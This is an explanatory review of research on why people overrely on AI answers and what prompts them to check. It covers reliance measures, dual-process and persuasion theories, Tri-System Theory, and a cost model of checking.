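# Dual-process accounts of human reliance on AI, and what makes people check its answers

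## What it means to rely on an AI too much, and how it is measured

In many kinds of work, an AI system now proposes an answer and a person decides whether to use it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) studied this decision among teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They attached wrong marks to identical student work and told some teachers that the mark came from an AI and others that it came from a human. The teachers could change the mark or let it stand. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they accepted an unfairly harsh mark more often when they believed that an AI had given it.

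Researchers use the term overreliance for accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. One explanation comes from dual-process theories, according to which people judge by quick impressions unless they have both a reason and the means to think an answer through. Evidence for and against this idea comes from experiments, questionnaires and observation of people at work, and most of it depends on a few measures that are easy to confuse.

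### Trust and reliance

Reliance means acting on the AI's answer, whereas trust is an attitude. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as the attitude that an automated agent will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable.

Trust in an AI and reliance on it can each occur without the other. A loan officer with forty files and an hour left may accept every suggestion from a system she thinks poorly of, while a colleague who admires the system may overrule it on a case he knows well. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

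Trust and reliance tend to go together. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, asked 285 American adults to rate pieces of financial advice, and trust in the advice was the strongest predictor of intended reliance (a standardised coefficient of 0.59). But the study defined intended reliance as how comfortable people would feel following the advice, so the result links one rating to another and doesn't show how many of them would have acted on bad advice.

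### Two reviewers and a hundred answers

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Anna accepts all of them. Ben checks them and rejects 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. Suppose also that he replaces each wrong answer he rejects with a right one, and each right answer he rejects with a wrong one. This always happens when a question has only two possible answers, such as whether to grant a loan.

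| Measure | How to compute it | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | Wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers seen | 20/20 = 100% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Underreliance rate | Right answers rejected ÷ right answers seen | 0/80 = 0% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Override rate | Answers rejected ÷ all answers seen | 0/100 = 0% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Selectivity | Acceptance rate for right answers minus acceptance rate for wrong ones | 100 − 100 = 0 points | 90 − 40 = 50 points |
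| Final accuracy | Right answers after review | 80 of 100 | 72 + 12 = 84 of 100 |

Anna and Ben rely on the AI differently, though their final scores are only four answers apart. Anna accepts its right and wrong answers at the same rate, so her selectivity is zero, while Ben accepts right answers far more often than wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at final accuracy might miss this difference.

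The override rate is not enough on its own. Carla, for example, also rejects 20 answers but picks them at random. On average she rejects 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones and finishes with 68 correct. Her override rate equals Ben's and her selectivity equals Anna's. Schoeffer and colleagues worked out the general limits, and by their formula anyone who rejects exactly 20 of these 100 answers can finish with between 60 and 100 correct. Anyone who rejects more than 40 will do worse than the AI alone.

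Authors define overreliance differently. Schoeffer and colleagues say a person overrelies when they accept a larger share of answers than the AI gets right. By that standard Ben, who accepts 80 answers from an AI that is right 80 times, relies on it exactly the right amount, even though eight of the answers he accepted were wrong. The measures in the table assess each answer separately, so they would count those eight as overreliance.

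Studies also need to report overreliance and underreliance together, because a change that lowers one may raise the other. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026), showing people the AI's advice later and only on some trials reduced overreliance, but it also made them reject correct advice more often. Underreliance can grow even when all the AI's advice is sound. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants who saw themselves as experts accepted less and less sound advice over a series of personal finance decisions.

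Whether a given amount of care improves accuracy depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, which in an experiment is usually the researcher's choice. Ben scores higher than Anna because the 12 errors he fixes outnumber the 8 right answers he spoils. Suppose instead that the AI were right 95 times in 100 and Ben checked exactly as well as before, rejecting 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. His selectivity would still be 50 points, but he would fix 3 errors and spoil 9 or 10 right answers, finishing near 88 while Anna got 95.

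### The standard experiment

To compute any of these rates, a researcher has to know which answers are wrong, so researchers usually plant the errors. They pick questions with known answers, decide which of the AI's answers will be wrong, and show them to participants who don't know which those are. Sometimes the answers don't come from an AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 7 of which used a simulated AI. The method also works for longer writing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Accepting a faulty draft counted as overreliance, and correcting or doubting a sound one counted as underreliance.

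Most such experiments also include a group that works without AI, which shows whether the AI's presence did harm. In one run by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and colleagues, accuracy fell from 27% without AI advice to 9% with it, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Presumably, some of the people who received the advice would have answered correctly without it. A comparison between an AI label and a human label, like the one the Greek teachers saw, measures only the effect of the label.

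The other main design choice is when to show the AI's answer. In a concurrent design, the person sees the question and the AI's answer together. In a sequential design, the person answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. Raees and Papangelis found sequential designs in 20 of their 22 studies and concurrent ones in 4, with some papers using both. The sequential design supports finer measures, and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, defines two. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. Someone who switches on six of ten such questions scores 60%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong.

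These measures avoid a weakness in the simpler ones, which don't show whether Ben checked a right answer before accepting it or already had the same answer in mind. But they are less realistic. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's answer, and that people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it.

### Two tests of how people think

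Experimenters often want to know who checks as well as how many do, and two instruments recur.

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which the economist Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost five cents. Because the arithmetic is easy, the test measures, at least in part, whether a person stops to question the first answer that comes to mind. Psychologists call fast thinking System 1 and slow, effortful thinking System 2. The test's main drawback is that it is well known, so someone who has seen the bat and ball problem before may simply remember the answer.

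The Cognitive Reflection Test also serves as the task. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people questions from it and optional access to a chatbot that they had altered to answer wrongly about half the time, according to *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026).

The Need for Cognition scale, introduced in 1982 by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, who also developed the Elaboration Likelihood Model of persuasion, is a questionnaire that measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People rate how well statements describe them, for instance that they prefer complicated problems to simple ones. The scale therefore relies on what people say they like, unlike the Cognitive Reflection Test, which records how they answer actual problems. Someone who enjoys hard thinking may still sometimes accept an AI's answer without checking it.

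### The older work on automation bias

Concern about this behaviour predates chatbots. Researchers who studied cockpits and, later, hospitals used the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, even when better information was available. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, distinguish two kinds of resulting error: commission, which is acting on a wrong recommendation without verifying it, and omission, which is failing to act because the aid raised no alarm.

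Automation bias is a tendency in people, so the term partly explains why they rely on a system too much, while an overreliance rate only counts how often they do. The older distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission also shows what the example of the hundred answers leaves out. The AI in that example always gives an answer, so every error is one of commission. A radiologist whose software marks nothing on a scan can make an error of omission, because there is no claim on the screen to doubt.

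*EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that assesses teaching videos. The developers planted errors in its output for experts to find. The experts caught 51% of the false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something that was. The gap is consistent with omissions being harder to question than statements, but it comes from one study of one task.

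Researchers have long disagreed about why people follow automation. Some attribute it to limited attention, since a person with several tasks watches the automated one least. Others think people choose to follow it to save effort. Romeo and Conti find support for both explanations, and report that people are more likely to trust an aid too much when its output is harder to verify.

### How common it is

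The rate at which people overrely on AI varies with the task, the reviewers and the number of errors, so a single figure would mean little. But researchers find overreliance wherever they look for it, even among experts. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 359 participants, people followed the chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. That is a selectivity of about 13 points. The *EduPanel* experts were more selective, at 34 points. They disagreed with 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs, but they still missed more than half of the errors. Knowing about the problem doesn't always prevent it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a reporter covering AI who lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI had made up.

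*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the usual reference on how well people perform with AI, pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with AI that classifies or predicts. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, this time by 0.35. The 0.35 figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments test the AI by itself. The researchers' checks on the agents' work were also small.

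The meta-analyses show poor selectivity, which includes both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, so the shortfall is not a measure of overreliance alone. Anna, who overrelies as much as anyone can, gets exactly the same score as the AI. In a task where people accept or reject answers, a team can score below its AI only by rejecting too many good answers for each bad one it catches. The 2024 analysis found losses where the AI was better than the person and gains where the person was better, so a good part of the shortfall probably comes from people overruling an AI that was right. Overreliance shows most clearly when people accept a wrong answer to a problem they could have solved unaided.

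It is less certain how far these findings apply to ordinary work. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) review 56 studies. They start from the premise that people overrely on AI advice without engaging with it analytically, and conclude that engagement helps people rely on it well but has drawbacks. Their main criticism is that the research largely neglects realistic decisions. In the smaller review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to what the participants knew. Crowd workers also risk very little by accepting a wrong answer about, for example, a stranger's loan.

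Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. They argue that an experimenter can say people lost accuracy through bias only after giving them the information a perfectly rational person would need to find the best decision. Of 39 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour in AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants that information in at least one condition. For example, if Anna cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, her best policy is to accept them all, since each rejection is four times as likely to spoil an answer as to fix one. Her overreliance rate would still be 100%.

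## The theories: two kinds of thinking and two routes to persuasion

Anna may have had no way of telling right answers from wrong ones, or perhaps she could have found some of the errors but didn't look. Psychologists have two bodies of theory about the second case, one from the study of reasoning and the other from the study of persuasion.

### Fast and slow thinking

The best-known account of reasoning is *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 produces impressions quickly and without effort, as when someone sees that a face is angry. System 2 does work that takes attention, such as multiplying 17 by 24. System 1 runs all the time, and people usually adopt its impressions with little thought. In the bat and ball problem, the impression is that the ball costs ten cents, and people who give that answer have adopted the impression without checking it.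 Kahneman treats the two systems as convenient fictions and doesn't claim that either corresponds to a particular part of the brain.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a stricter version. Both had used the labels System 1 and System 2, but they switched to Type 1 and Type 2 processing because the old labels suggest that the brain has exactly two systems. Fast thinking comes from many sources, including emotional reactions, inborn abilities and skills practised until they are automatic. Writers on AI have mostly kept the older names.

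Earlier theorists listed many paired features of the two kinds of thinking, such as fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, associative and rule-based, and biased and correct. Evans and Stanovich treat very few of these as essential. In their account, fast thinking is autonomous, meaning that it starts whenever its trigger appears, and it makes little demand on working memory, which holds a small amount of information while people use it. Slow thinking needs working memory and allows what they call cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition apart from what one believes. Checking an AI's answer seems to require this ability, because a reviewer who asks what would follow if the answer were wrong has to hold that supposition in mind while looking at the answer.

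The other features on the lists often, but not always, accompany one kind of thinking or the other, so both fast and slow thinking can produce right or wrong answers. Evans and Stanovich distinguish benign environments, where familiar cues lead people to good answers, from hostile ones, where the cues mislead or where someone, such as an advertiser, has arranged them for their own advantage. Fluent and confident writing used to be at least modest evidence that the writer knew the subject. A language model can write fluently whether or not its answer is right, so the habit of trusting fluent writing, which served readers well with human authors, may mislead them here.

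David Melnikoff and John Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, object that the features don't cluster into two types. A practised typist intends to type yet barely attends to her fingers, which mixes a feature of slow thinking with one of fast thinking. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer had made an earlier form of the objection, pointing out that six pairs of features allow 64 combinations, of which a two-type theory would fill only two. Evans and Stanovich had already replied that no theorist had claimed that all the features always go together, and that a theory of two types needs only one feature that reliably separates them.

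That reply saves the theory but narrows its claims. If speed often accompanies System 1 but doesn't define it, then a researcher who finds that someone accepted an AI's answer in four seconds hasn't shown which kind of thinking they used. Evans and Stanovich themselves list inferring the type of thinking from its speed among the common fallacies.

Their better evidence comes from experiments that interfere with slow thinking. In one set of studies, people judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. When the conclusion was believable (some addictive things are not cigarettes), 71% accepted an invalid argument. When it was unbelievable (some millionaires are not rich people), only 10% accepted an argument of the same form. Other researchers then made people answer quickly or hold something in memory while they reasoned. Logical accuracy fell, and believability influenced people's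 judgments more. The errors all favoured believable conclusions, whereas one would expect more guessing if the pressure had only made the task harder. The parallel for AI would be a hurried reviewer whose mistakes lean towards the AI's answer.

Ability alone isn't enough either. Evans and Stanovich report that people of higher cognitive ability resisted believable but invalid conclusions better than others only when the experimenters told them to reason logically. Stanovich explains this by dividing slow thinking into two levels. One is the capacity for demanding reasoning, which intelligence tests measure, and the other is the disposition to begin it, which questionnaires such as the Need for Cognition scale are meant to measure. These levels correspond closely to the ability condition (the time, attention, knowledge and material that checking needs) and the motivation condition (enough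 reason to make the effort).

### What calls slow thinking in

Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich all hold a default-interventionist view, in which fast thinking supplies a default answer and slow thinking may or may not intervene. Steven Sloman proposed instead that both kinds run side by side and compete. Evans and Stanovich reply that fast thinking would then have to wait for slow thinking every time, and that working memory is too limited to use on every judgment.

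A theory in which deliberate thinking intervenes only occasionally must explain what prompts it. One prompt is conflict, either between two answers that come to mind or between an answer and something the person knows. Brain-imaging studies that Evans and Stanovich cite link detecting conflict between belief and logic to the anterior cingulate cortex, and overriding belief to parts of the right prefrontal cortex. Another prompt is a weak "feeling of rightness", the psychologist Valerie Thompson's term for how sure a person feels of their first answer. She and her colleagues found that people who feel sure of a first answer spend less time rethinking it and are less likely to change it, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy.

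An AI's answer can fail to trigger either prompt. A person who reads it before working on the question has no answer of her own for it to contradict. If the text is also fluent and gives reasons, it may feel right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) similarly argues that people may skip effortful reasoning when an AI's output is fast, fluent and seemingly authoritative, and may think harder when it is awkward or unexpected.

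The idea that awkwardness triggers System 2 has less support than it once seemed to. A well-known 2007 experiment found that people solved more Cognitive Reflection Test problems when the font was hard to read. In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number of correct answers. Conflict over content therefore looks more likely than awkward style to trigger System 2.

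Wim De Neys questions the usual view that fast thinking produces the tempting error and slow thinking corrects it. He and Bence Bago asked people to answer reasoning problems under a deadline while remembering a pattern, and then to answer again with no time limit. Most people whose final answer was right had also been right the first time. De Neys concludes that people have several intuitions of different strengths, some of them logically correct, and that they deliberate when two are about equally strong. This needn't refute Evans and Stanovich, who already allowed that fast thinking can be right.

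It does change where one would expect people to notice an AI's errors. An experienced bookkeeper may sense that a tax figure is too high before she has calculated anything, and that unease prompts her to check it with a calculator. A trainee feels no unease at the same figure. Making him pause won't give him the bookkeeper's intuition, but it may give him time to look up the rate.

### Persuasion by argument and by cue

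Theories of reasoning typically describe a person working on a problem. When an AI gives an answer, the person also has another party's solution to consider, a situation social psychologists have studied for decades as persuasion. By the 1970s their results were inconsistent. An expert source made a message more convincing in some experiments, made no difference in others, and made it less convincing in a few. Petty and Cacioppo developed the Elaboration Likelihood Model (ELM) to make sense of these results.

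*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines elaboration as the extent to which a person thinks carefully about the information relevant to an issue. It runs along a continuum from no thought to a full examination of every argument. In the paper's example, the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. At one end of the continuum, someone goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new rules. At the other, someone supports the plan because she trusts the Secretary, or opposes it because she opposes any tax increase. Opposing it for that reason takes as little thought as supporting it on trust. By the same reasoning, a person who rejects every AI suggestion on principle is no more thoughtful than Anna.

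Petty and Cacioppo call persuasion by the arguments themselves the central route, and persuasion by simple cues, such as the source's reputation, the peripheral route. How closely a person scrutinizes the arguments varies along a continuum and depends on motivation and ability. Motivation rises with personal relevance, responsibility for the outcome and Need for Cognition. Ability depends on things like prior knowledge, freedom from distraction and a message that makes sense. Close scrutiny requires both, so someone who cares a great deal but can't follow the arguments has to fall back on cues. As scrutiny falls, cues count for relatively more, so most real judgments will draw on both arguments and cues.

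People can think hard about something without judging it fairly. Petty and Cacioppo allow that an existing attitude can steer elaboration, so that a person searches for thoughts that favour one side. A reviewer who wants to prove that an AI can't do her job may study its answers closely and still reject good ones.

The model also lets one variable have several effects. Suppose an AI displays "95% sure" beside its answer. If the reader knows that the system's figures are usually accurate, the number is evidence and works as an argument. If she merely finds a number reassuring, it works as a cue. A figure of 55% may prompt her to start thinking. This flexibility helps explain the old contradictions about expert sources, but it also makes the model easy to fit to any result after the fact. To find out whether people are weighing arguments, researchers have to vary the quality of the arguments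 and see whether people respond to the difference.

### The experiment of 1981

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor wanted ideas for policy changes and that the psychology department was helping to rate recorded statements for broadcast quality. Each student then listened to a recording in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. Half the students believed that changes would come the following year and affect them, and half that changes would come in ten years. Half thought that the recording drew on a report by a high school class, and half on one by a national commission that a Princeton professor chaired.

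The recordings also differed in the strength of their arguments. Some students heard eight strong ones, for example that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. Others heard eight weak ones, for example that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. The researchers chose the arguments by testing them beforehand, counting an argument as strong if it drew mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it drew mostly objections.

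| When the exam would start, and the source | Agreement after strong arguments | Agreement after weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year, commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| Next year, school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
| In ten years, commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| In ten years, school class | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

The scores are standardised, so one unit is roughly one standard deviation, and students who heard no recording scored −0.18. When the exam was coming soon, agreement depended on how strong the arguments were and hardly at all on the source. When it was ten years off, students agreed more with the commission than with the school class, whichever set of arguments they heard, and the commission's weak arguments persuaded them nearly as well as its strong ones.

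The last column is similar to selectivity, since it subtracts agreement with a bad case from agreement with a good one. On average, it is about three times as large for students with something at stake as for those with nothing at stake. But each group had only about 18 students, and the finding that expertise mattered more when the exam was distant only just reached statistical significance. Students with nothing at stake may still have noticed the arguments when the source was a school class. The difference of 0.52 suggests they did, but it is too uncertain to confirm this with groups of this size.

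Two smaller results are relevant to AI. Students who remembered more of the arguments didn't agree more, which suggests that agreement depended on how they judged the arguments, not how many they had taken in. Students also rated the author as better qualified after strong arguments (7.6 on an 11-point scale) than after weak ones (4.9), a bigger difference than the label made. If people judge expertise by the quality of an argument, an AI that argues well for a wrong answer will seem more expert.

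Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. An earlier experiment tested ability instead of motivation. According to Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a textbook chapter, Petty and colleagues had students in 1976 listen to a proposal to halve their tuition while recording the position of an X that flashed on a screen. Students who saw an X every 15 seconds agreed only with strong arguments, while those who saw one every 5 seconds agreed with weak ones too. Overreliance on AI is similar, in that people accept wrong answers much as the distracted students accepted weak arguments.

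### How sure is sure enough

Shelly Chaiken developed a related theory, the heuristic-systematic model. Systematic processing is close to the central route, and heuristic processing means applying a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right". In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), people with a stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the speaker. People with little at stake were swayed by a likable speaker but not by the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues were not fully convinced that the first group was processing systematically, because a listener can notice that there are six arguments without weighing any of them. Similarly, a long AI answer with many headings might persuade even an interested reader by its length.

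Chaiken later proposed, with Akiva Liberman and Alice Eagly (1989), that people want a certain degree of confidence in each judgment, called the sufficiency threshold, and put in only as much effort as it takes to reach it. A nurse might want to be 95% sure of a drug dose but only 70% sure of the wording of an email. If the rule "this system is usually right" makes her 90% sure of each, she will check the dose and send the email as it stands.

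On this account, there are two ways to make people check more. One is to raise the confidence they want, for instance by making them answerable for mistakes. The other is to lower the confidence they have, for instance by showing them the system's past errors. It follows that an AI can suppress checking even in people who care about the result, by sounding sure enough to give them the confidence they want.

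The model also allows both kinds of processing at once. Someone may read an AI's explanation line by line but, because she trusts the system, give it the benefit of the doubt wherever it is vague. The cue has then shaped the outcome despite her effort, and the time she spent reading would not reveal its influence.

### An AI's answer as a message

Michels, Ochmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Acceptance of AI-based Recommendations*, propose using the ELM to study algorithmic advice, treating the advice as a persuasive message. Explanations and information about the system's performance would count as arguments, and an option's position in a list or an attractive design would count as cues. They predict that arguments will increase acceptance more among people who enjoy thinking or are involved in the task, and that cues will increase it more among everyone else. They hoped this would explain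 why people avoid algorithms in some studies and prefer them in others. The paper describes research in progress and has no data.

However, the overall acceptance rate is an incomplete measure of this idea. In the 1981 experiment, involvement made students agree more with strong arguments and less with weak ones. The corresponding prediction for AI is that a person who is both motivated and able to check will accept more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Her overall acceptance rate could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how often the AI is right.

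Even that prediction assumes that careful thought can expose a wrong answer, which the persuasion experiments did not need to assume. There is no correct opinion about a graduation exam, and those studies counted an argument as strong if students had found it convincing. But an AI's answer is often right or wrong, and a language model can give convincing reasons for a wrong one. If it invents a court case and describes it in perfect legal form, a lawyer who studies the text carefully but cannot look the case up may be more persuaded than one who skims it. So the ability condition has to include access to the material needed for checking, as well as the reader's skill and time.

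Persuasion theory also fits reliance on AI imperfectly because a belief about an AI's advice may not need to last. According to Petty and Cacioppo, attitudes that people form by the central route last longer and better resist counterarguments. But a person who approves a loan on an AI's advice has usually finished with the matter, so a belief that came from a cue may never be tested later.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from dual-process theory and suggest that people seldom judge each AI recommendation and its explanation. Instead, people form general rules about whether and when to follow the AI. They then treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent overall, so its presence may increase trust whatever it contains. The researchers tested designs that interrupt these habits. The designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

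Someone who accepts an answer without thinking about it may be making a snap judgment, or may be applying a standing rule that they once thought hard about. Anna, for example, may have tested the system for a month before deciding to accept everything. If she uses one rule for every answer, her selectivity will be zero however sensible the rule is. If she has learned that the system does well on invoices and badly on contracts, and treats them differently, she can reach a fair degree of selectivity without examining any single answer.

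Q. Vera Liao and S. Shyam Sundar (2022) build on this kind of shortcut in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*. Their MATCH model describes how cues convey an AI system's trustworthiness to users. The cues come from what the system produces, from features that reveal how it works (such as an accuracy figure) and from the way people interact with it, and each can trigger a rule of thumb. Liao and Sundar expect people to keep using such rules, so they ask designers to choose cues that match how trustworthy the system really is, and preferably ones that are hard to fake. The result of an independent audit, for example, would be harder to fake than a courteous tone.

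MATCH, a conceptual model that Liao and Sundar offer as guidance for designers, helps show that a cue can protect people from wrong answers if it varies with the accuracy of each answer. Much of the discussion assumes that only analytical checking can do this. A confidence figure that falls when the AI is likely to be wrong would let even a lazy reader reject the answers most likely to be wrong. A certificate that appears beside every answer would not help the reader tell which ones to reject, even if the system had fully earned it.

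### Is an AI a third system?

Shaw and Nave object that dual-process theories assume all thinking takes place in the brain. They add a System 3, which they define as external, automated, data-driven reasoning that responds to the user. Their Tri-System Theory names several routes a person may take to an answer, and the bat and ball problem can illustrate them.

| Route | Path | What someone might do |
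|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 | Write down ten cents |
| Deliberation | System 1, then doubt, then System 2 | Notice that the total is too high and work out five cents |
| Cognitive offloading | Own reasoning, then AI, then own reasoning | Set up the equation, have the AI solve it and see whether the result fits |
| Cognitive surrender | Brief System 1, then AI | Read the problem, ask the AI and enter its answer |
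| Autopilot | AI only | Paste in the problem unread and copy the answer |
| Hybrid routes | Loops between the systems | Get the AI's answer first, then verify, override or rationalise it |

Cognitive surrender, the row that has drawn attention, means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, whereas a person who offloads still directs the reasoning. Shaw and Nave also describe surrender as a broader dependence than automation bias, which they take to concern particular errors. They don't regard surrender as always irrational, since deferring to a system better than oneself may be the best policy.

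They found that people did better than an unaided group when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and they treat this as the mark of surrender. But we can't tell from the scores alone which route people took. The chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, so a person who had already thought of ten cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer had no conflict to notice, and ordinary dual-process theory explains why she stopped there. It explains less well why people did worse than those with no chatbot, since some must have given up, or never looked for, an answer they would otherwise have found. Even so, someone who tried to check the chatbot's reasoning and failed would score the same as someone who never tried.

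Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, doubt that a third system is needed. People have long accepted a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and these critics expect that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would have much the same effect as an AI. The Greek teachers deferred more to a mark when it had an AI label, which is some evidence that the two aren't completely equivalent. But a stronger tendency to defer is still deference, and it doesn't by itself call for a third system.

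The neatest objection from Bergamaschi Ganapini and her colleagues is that the word "surrender" implies giving in to something outside oneself, so an AI that people surrender to can't be one of the mind's own systems. They also ask whether AI is cognitive at all, since Systems 1 and 2 both involve understanding and many philosophers deny that AI understands anything. They treat this question as contested and leave it open.

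They are promoting their own theory, "System 0", which holds that AI shapes thinking before either human system engages, for example by choosing and ordering search results. The theory may well describe a growing share of AI use, but it is hard to connect with the measures of reliance. When the AI never gives a person an answer, she has nothing to accept or reject, so selectivity doesn't apply.

Experiments on checking do not depend on whether a chatbot counts as part of the mind. But unlike the ELM, Shaw and Nave's routes include the user's choice of whether and when to ask. In persuasion research, the message arrives whether or not the listener wants it. Someone who asks a chatbot before thinking has no answer of their own to compare with the reply, and experiments can test whether the order of thinking and asking matters.

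### If there is only one kind of thinking

Kruglanski's objection is more basic than the one about clustering features. He and Gigerenzer argue that intuition and deliberation both apply rules to evidence and differ only in how demanding the rules are. On this view, "the author is an expert, so the claim is probably true" and "test scores rose, so the exam works" are the same kind of inference. The 1981 experiment can be read this way. A sentence described the source, while the arguments filled a recording, so students with little at stake may have relied on the source only because it was easier to use.

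Evans and Stanovich reply that two kinds of thinking can both be described by rules without sharing a mechanism. They point to the separate brain regions involved, and to evidence that cognitive ability predicts success on problems that need slow thinking much better than on those that intuition can solve. They concede that a conflict between belief and logic shows, by itself, only that there are two influences on an answer, not two processes. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, objects that their default-interventionist model, in which thinking begins with a default and may continue, looks much like the single-process model they reject.

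Most of what these theories predict about AI doesn't depend on whether there are two kinds of thinking or one. If there is only one kind, and people do more or less of it, they should still tell right answers from wrong ones better when the result matters to them and when they have the time and knowledge to check. Pressure should still push their errors towards the AI's answer, because that answer is the evidence that takes the least effort to use. Need for Cognition should still predict who makes the effort. Chaiken's threshold should also still apply, since it concerns how much people think rather than what kind of thinking they do.

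On a single-process view, the prediction about cues and arguments still holds in a modified form, in which a hurried reader uses whatever is easy to use, including an argument. A one-line note that an invoice's total doesn't match its items should then help her about as much as a warning label, whereas a strict division between the routes predicts that she would miss it. If the single-process view is right, designers can gain a good deal by making errors easier to see, even for people who don't intend to think hard.

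Dual-process accounts would have to drop the idea that people switch from a worse kind of thinking to a better one. An enforced pause would help only people who used it to consider something new. De Neys's results also suggest this, since on his account many people who catch an error have the right answer, or suspect it, from the start.

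## Checking as a choice about effort

Most theories of thinking explain why a person fails to work through an AI's answer, but a person may also decide that checking it isn't worthwhile. Checking takes time and effort, and if most of the answers are right, most checks will find no errors. On this view, someone who accepts a wrong answer may have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

### A rule for when to check

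A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost low should check an answer when

e × d × L > c

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and c is the effort of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

Suppose Dan reviews invoices that an AI has filled in. In this invented example, a check costs $2 of his time and catches 60% of errors, an uncaught error costs $100, and he never rejects a correct invoice.

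| AI's error rate | Dan's share of the loss | What a check is worth to Dan | Does he check? | Errors left | Total cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | $3.00 | Yes | 2% | $4 |
| 3% | All | $1.80 | No | 3% | $3 |
| 2% | All | $1.20 | No | 2% | $2 |
| 5% | One tenth | $0.30 | No | 5% | $5 |

When the AI is wrong on 5% of invoices, Dan checks every one and catches three of the five errors in each hundred, leaving two. If his company replaces it with an AI that is wrong on 2%, he stops checking and both errors go through, so the invoices are no more accurate than before. If he also stopped checking an AI with a 3% error rate, three errors in each hundred would go through, more than with the original AI.

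The total cost of Dan's time and the uncaught errors falls from $4 an invoice to $2, so the company benefits from the better AI through saved work. Dan's overreliance rate rises from 40% to 100%, which would look like a problem on its own, even though he hasn't become careless.

In the last row, Dan bears only a tenth of the loss, so a check at the 5% error rate is worth just 30 cents to him. He skips it, and each invoice costs $5 on average instead of $4. With so small a share, he would check only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. To make checking worthwhile for him at 5%, he would have to bear at least two thirds of the loss. Few employees bear that much, so skipping a check can be sensible for the reviewer but bad for the employer or the customer.

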